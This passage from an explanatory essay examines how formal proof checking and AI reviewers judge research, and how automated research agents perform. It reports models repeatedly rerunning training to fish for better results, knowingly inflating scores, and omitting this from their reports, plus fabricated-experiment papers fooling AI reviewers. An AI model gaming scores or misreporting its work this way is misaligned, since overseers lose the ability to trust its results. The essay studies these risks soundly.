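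Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because a computer can't always decide whether a text defines what it refers to. The result is about translating all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a person or a machine translating a particular paper faithfully.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales says took 11 days to generate, stays closer to its sources. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare selected passages with the published papers and a second agent challenge the first one's findings. The code follows the classical strategy. A solution to Fermat's equation could be used to build an elliptic curve, and that curve would have to match a *modular form* (a highly symmetrical function) of a kind that doesn't exist.

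However, many of the intermediate results differ from those in the papers. One of the sources defines a modular curve by its geometry, while the Lean code requires only a modular form whose coefficients match certain numbers calculated from the curve. Asher's agents couldn't find a theorem in the code that connects the two definitions. Some other results cover only the curves needed for Fermat's theorem. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error, but a reader can't assume that Lean has checked every theorem in the papers as originally stated.

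Asher's agents might have missed something, and an earlier attempt to use AI for such comparisons went badly. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined a book that was supposedly 56% complete and found no accurate statements among those he checked.

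People who formalise a proof themselves usually test the written argument too, because they work through it step by step and notice where it fails. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in 2020 to find out whether a proof was correct. A team finished formalising it in 2022. This is another case of joint production, since the same work checks both the theorem and the argument. Machine translation can check the theorem without testing the written argument.

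### From checked code to understanding

A formal check is only the start of a chain that runs from code to understanding, and each link can fail separately.

| Link | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| From checked code to the intended theorem | The formal statement says something else, or all the checkers share a weakness |
| From a true theorem to a correct written argument | The written proof takes a different route and contains an error, or nobody has written one |
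| From a correct written argument to understanding | Nobody reads it, or readers can confirm each step without seeing why the theorem is true |

Better software can make the first link very strong, though a person still has to read the statement. The second link requires someone to compare two long proofs, a task Bastounis and colleagues found delicate and very time-consuming, and no program tests the third link.

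In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they cite from one another's papers either, though with a human proof, at least the author has usually been through the argument.

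People began trying to understand the Riemann proof while the checks were still running. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into fourteen components and links them to the Lean code. Like Rubinstein's guide, it derives the hypothesis from one difficult estimate about prime numbers, but in this one the deduction has a separate formal check. Running another checker would make people slightly more certain that the estimate is true, but they would still have to work out why.

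## Tests of AI as a judge of research

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but somebody still has to decide whether it was worth proving. Most sciences have no comparable tool even for checking correctness. AI systems that do research have to choose which ideas to pursue and which results to keep, so they need some way to score research. Developers may also train them to produce work that scores well. If an automated judge (an AI system that scores or ranks research in place of human reviewers) supplies the score, that score becomes a target, and the judge will probably face more optimisation pressure than any journal's reviewers have.

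### Whether judging is easier than producing

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, have argued about this for years because a leading plan is for AI systems to do much of the alignment research. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, gave five reasons in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One was that "evaluation is easier than generation". He considered this a very general principle that also holds for alignment research.

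Checking an answer is clearly easier than finding it for some problems. Anyone can multiply 1,009 by 2,003 and get 2,021,027, but finding those two factors from the product takes much longer. Formal proof is the best example in research, since a computer can check in minutes a proof that took months to find.

It is less clear that evaluation is easier than generation when work is selected for a reviewer's approval. A reader of Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that choosing strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. "Evaluation is not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem", the reader wrote. A referee may judge ordinary papers well and still misjudge one that a machine picked from a million because the referee would like it.

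One answer is that people already depend on evaluation to tell good human alignment proposals from bad ones. But an AI system could write thousands of versions of a proposal and submit the one the reviewer likes best, which human researchers don't do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating it safely, but his survey of what could go wrong begins with the difficulty of evaluating the work, which arises even when AI systems aren't working against people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is estimating the probability that the next generation of AI agents isn't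 secretly pursuing its own aims. If every expert tends to make the same mistake, asking more experts won't reveal it. Honest AI agents could then produce a safety assessment that is convincing and badly wrong.

All of these are arguments about future systems. Several experiments have tested how well people and machines judge research now.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

Judging a research idea takes less work than carrying it out and judging the results. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The researchers wrote project ideas, and reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

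Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ratings predicted the quality of the finished projects. They randomly assigned one idea each to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. Fifty-eight reviewers, again without knowing the source of each idea, then scored the projects.

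| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas had led on all four scores but lost every lead, and their scores fell by significantly more than those of the human ideas. It's less certain that they ended up worse than the human ideas. The final differences are statistically significant on some scores if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but on none if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer, because several reviews of one project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

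Reviewers seem to have given the untested ideas the benefit of the doubt. Many comments assumed the method would work, and one reviewer admitted the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once there were results, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat simple alternatives. One AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others proposed having people assess the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The switch made those projects less impressive, but leaving them out hardly changed the findings.

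The early ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas would turn out well. The correlation between an idea's early and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. In this sample, a laboratory that funded the highest-rated proposals would have done little better than one that chose at random, though with so few ideas, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

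Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the outcomes of past projects, so that it could estimate an idea's chances of success before anyone spends 100 hours on it. Such a model might well predict outcomes better than the reviewers did. But it would also be another proxy, and a system that generated ideas to score well on it could find the ones it overrates. The experiment covers only ideas for better prompting of language models, and the model that wrote them is now more than two years old, so current models may have a smaller gap.

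### The human baseline

Human judges of finished papers aren't very consistent either. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

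Both figures can be true because conferences reject most papers. Suppose two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers and disagree on 25. Then each accepts about 12 papers that the other rejects, which is about half of its choices. Two committees that picked papers at random would disagree on about 37.

Agreement of 75% with a committee is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected every paper would score the same if the committee rejected 75% of them. To be informative, a test of an automated judge has to count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

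In *The AI Scientist* (2024), Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues describe a system that writes machine-learning papers and then reviews them. They ran the reviewer on 500 papers from the ICLR conference, whose decisions were public.

| Judge | Agreement with the conference | Accepted papers it would reject | Rejected papers it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 73% | 52% | 17% |
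| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 70% | 39% | 31% |
| Program that rejects everything, if a quarter of papers get in | 75% | 100% | 0% |

The AI reviewer rejected fewer of the papers that had been accepted, but it would have accepted nearly twice as many of those that had been rejected. The second error is more worrying for automated research, because a machine can write another weak paper the next day, whereas a person spends months on one. If the reviewer's errors were independent, a weak paper that a machine rewrote and submitted three times would have about a two-in-three chance of being accepted at least once.

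The human and AI figures come from different conferences, so small differences between them mean little. The model may also have seen the papers and the decisions on them during training, which would inflate its results. Both columns measure agreement with the conference's decisions, many of which another committee would have reversed.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Conferences have so far mostly used AI to assist human reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about half of them and privately advised the reviewers to clarify vague criticisms, look again at parts of the paper they might have missed, and reword unprofessional remarks.

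Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received advice, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers read 100 revised reviews alongside the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, the sample included only reviews whose authors had followed most of the advice. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that length sways people who assess reviews.

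The trial provides little evidence about AI as a judge of research, because the system never saw the reviewers' scores and nobody asked it to assess a paper's quality. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the advice group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Clearer reviews may help authors a great deal without changing which papers are accepted.

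For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference gave every paper that reached full review, 22,977 in all, one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews included no score or recommendation. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all the AI reviews in under a day, for less than a dollar each.

Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Nearly half of the committee members said the AI review had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to find, and nearly half said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Respondents knew which review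 came from the AI, and because they volunteered, people with strong feelings about AI may be overrepresented.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in published papers to see how many their system would report. They compared the system with a language model prompted once for a review.

| Where the flaw was | Found by a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| How the paper frames its problem | 35% | 67% |
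| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments and their evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All flaws | 43% | 64% |

The full system was much better, but both were weakest on significance. One stage looked only for significance problems and found 53% of them, so the system lost some of its findings when it combined everything into one review. AI also planted the flaws and judged whether the reviews mentioned them. The test doesn't show how often the system reported problems in papers that had none, and no human reviewers took it.

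The survey supports this, since the most common complaint in its written comments was that AI reviews failed to judge a paper's novelty, significance and likely impact. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites separate research that found AI reviewers paid too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with experts. AI reviewers therefore seem best at the parts of reviewing that have fairly definite answers. A score based on their reviews would favour papers with few visible mistakes, including dull ones.

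These tests used papers whose authors weren't writing for an AI reviewer. Some of the AAAI respondents worried that authors would start to write for the AI's preferences at the expense of the science. *BadScientist* (2025) tested an extreme case, in which machine-written papers reported experiments that had never happened. AI reviewers accepted these papers at rates of up to 82%. They often detected signs that something was wrong but gave those signs too little weight and passed the paper anyway.

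### Handing over a whole project

Developers sometimes test an AI researcher by submitting its papers for blind review. One of three papers written by the second version of the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues object that machine-written papers cost little to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. A reviewer who has only a few hours may also miss that a finding is wrong or already known.

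In a different test, called a shadow evaluation, researchers took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that humans had submitted to NeurIPS and gave it to an AI agent that couldn't see the paper. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

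The agents read the literature and did all of the engineering, which included repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for negative findings that the evidence didn't support. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One grader called a central inference "a huge leap", because the agent had concluded that no signal could work after a few had failed.

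This is also one of the better tests of automated judges, because the agents repeatedly sought AI reviews of their drafts. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults the experts later found. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones and mostly returned a "Weak Reject". An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. The agents responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which answers a reviewer's objection without improving the research.

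A judge that reliably recognised bad research would be very useful for training better research agents. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their reviewer was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic's strongest model at the time wasn't available for the test. The graders knew that an AI had done the work and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team were also publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, the team saw most of the same failures when it repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the criticisms are specific enough for other experts to check.

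Epoch AI used a numerical score instead of an expert's judgment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models, each with 3,000 hours of chip time, tried to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its main training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

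GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training and excluding improvements that broke the rules. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Two newer models didn't fully match the human method, although they had probably read about it in their training data.

Both models overstated what they had done. They repeatedly ran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, though their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This kind of best-of-n selection favors lucky runs, as when a company tests many versions of a chatbot and publishes only the best score. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

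The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the agents' records, although most of the collaborators they had surveyed expected the agents to select favourable results. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result when it had an open question and a reviewer, but fished for a higher number when it had one to beat. This fits Goodhart's law, but there were only a couple of runs and the instructions differed in many other ways.

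### What the scores say about the speed of research

If AI can speed up AI research, better models could help to build still better ones. Estimates of how fast this is happening depend heavily on tasks that a computer can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, states that the time horizon on METR's original tasks doubles about every four months. METR has now added tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

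METR also included tasks that are hard to score, and models remain weaker at these than at coding. Newsroom America describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second task directly tests judgement in a subject where no program can confirm the answer.

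In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR had unusual access to the company's internal data, but outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

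The estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern in public data. Progress sped up on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted these fields, and computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much. High scores also don't guarantee acceptable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though the six included the two highest-scoring models on its general index of capabilities.

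Suppose a research team spends half its time on engineering and half on choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster and the rest no faster, the team works about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if the engineering took no time, the team would be only twice as fast. A benchmark that covered only the engineering would show a tenfold gain in the first case and an unlimited gain in the second.

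METR's estimate partly avoids this problem because it measures how quickly the resulting models improve, rather than how quickly people complete a task. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers a doubling strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. He also says it rules out the most extreme claims that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit of extra research labour, though such a shortage could still matter later. He thinks some of the recent acceleration came from new training methods making progress easier, not only from AI doing more of the work.

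Whether the unmeasured half of research holds back AI development depends on what developers are trying to achieve. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI work needs open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores. A company that wants a model to write working code may make a lot of progress by optimising for tests, but finding out whether the model is safe is much more like the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Work on making models capable could therefore speed up much more than work on finding out whether people can trust them.

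### Designs for a safer score

The most direct remedy is a hidden audit measure, which the research agent can't see or optimise for. Anthropic tried a similar approach with AI agents that searched for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in a language model, such as deception. The agents improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks without making it less capable. The researchers then tested the best method against deception on a separate set of longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger. The improvement persisted in both tests, and the method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

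This is encouraging, because the gain could easily have disappeared outside the benchmark. The agents could be useful here because someone had already found two ways to measure deception. A fuzzy task may not have even one good measure. A hidden test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a laboratory tries 500 methods and keeps whichever scores best on the audit, it is optimising for the audit, and the winner's score will exaggerate its quality, as in the experiments on over-optimised reward models.

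Waiting for later outcomes works when a good outcome is easy to recognise. In Si and colleagues' experiment, 100 hours of work per idea was enough to remove an advantage that reviewers had believed in. But such tests are slow and expensive when a machine can produce thousands of ideas. Also, a funder that pays by results after one year will get research that looks good after one year. One compromise is to carry out a random sample of ideas, including some with low ratings, because otherwise nobody would discover that the ratings had rejected good ideas.

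Replication, in which someone else repeats the work, is a good defence against lucky results. Epoch AI's models gained part of their scores by keeping the best of many repeated runs, and a fresh run would not usually reproduce that luck. But replication can't show that a result matters. In the shadow evaluations, the agents supplied code that reproduced every result in their papers, and the experts still rejected both papers. Replication also has to be independent to be worth much, because a second copy of the same model may well repeat the first copy's mistake.

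Experts could check random papers for what a computer can't score. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 machine-written papers and pays experts to examine a random 50. If 10 are unsound, the funder can estimate that about 20% of all the papers are unsound, give or take 11 percentage points. Checks can also deter cheating. If a company submits 20 unsound papers, there is a 64% chance that the experts will examine at least one of them. If the funder uses an automated score to choose winners, it should also check a sample of the winners, because picking only the highest-scoring papers tends to favor overrated work.

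These checks take a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues could manage only two papers because a shadow evaluation takes experts days. Experts also make mistakes, as the NeurIPS committees did. Getting several opinions on each paper will average out much of the experts' random disagreement, but not the shared mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues. An expert who has spent months on the same question, as the graders in the shadow evaluations had, is probably less likely to miss a fundamental flaw, but few research questions have such an expert available.

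Funders and conferences could also require developers to report every attempt, because an acceptance means much more from a system that submitted one paper than from one that submitted 300. The rule would take little effort to follow, but it depends on honest reporting unless someone outside the developer keeps the records.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes a narrower role for AI, in which it would check human reviews for missing evidence, omissions and ratings that don't match the reasons given, while people kept the power to decide. The ICLR trial shows that a large conference can run something similar. Conferences would measure the extra work these checks cause, how people resolve disagreements with the AI, and *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. Human reviewers who have adopted the AI's view can no longer check it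 independently.

The AAAI pilot gives only weak evidence of how large this effect might be. About 14% of surveyed committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, but people often don't notice what has influenced them. A conference could measure the effect by showing the AI review to a random half of its reviewers before they score a paper and to the other half afterwards.
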